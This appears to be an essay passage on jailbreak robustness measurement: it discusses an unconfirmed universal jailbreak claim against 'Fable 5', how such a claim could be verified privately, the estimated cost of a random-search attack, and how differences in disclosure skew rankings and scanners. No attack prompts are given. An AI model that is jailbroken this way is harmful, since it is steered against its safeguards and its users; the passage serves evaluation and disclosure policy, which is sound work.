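On July 24, 2026, a researcher claimed to have a technique that works on every major model, including Fable 5. No developer or independent tester seems to have publicly confirmed the claim. Ten days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited GPT-5.6 Sol as the most recent case of a universal jailbreak in an advanced model. They described the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 shutdown as narrow and "alleged".

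The researcher could prove the claim without publishing the technique. A trusted tester could run it on a new list of goals, with a cut-off fixed in advance, and publish only the success rate for each model. If the claim is true, it would affect absolute figures much more than rankings, because a technique that works equally well on every model makes them all look worse without changing their order. FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,200 to break Fable 5 is the cost of a random search, and somebody who already had a working technique would pay only for the queries.

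Differences in disclosure distort a ranking more, because some developers let researchers publish their findings and others keep them secret. Suppose researchers report 20 equally serious jailbreaks to each of two developers. Developer A lets them publish after a fix, and developer B never does. A ranking based on public jailbreaks would count 20 for A and none for B, so A would look worse only because it allowed publication.

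A scanner would get the opposite result from the same reports. It can turn A's 20 published jailbreaks into probes, but not B's 20 unpublished ones. A passes because it has already fixed all 20 of its own, while B fails any that transfer to its model. Nobody tests B's jailbreaks on A's model, so A's users don't learn whether they work there, and A can't fix any that do.

Publishing how many reports each developer received, how severe they were and how long they took to fix would correct the first ranking without revealing any attack. Correcting the second ranking would also require the jailbreaks themselves, which a clearinghouse could run privately on every developer's models.
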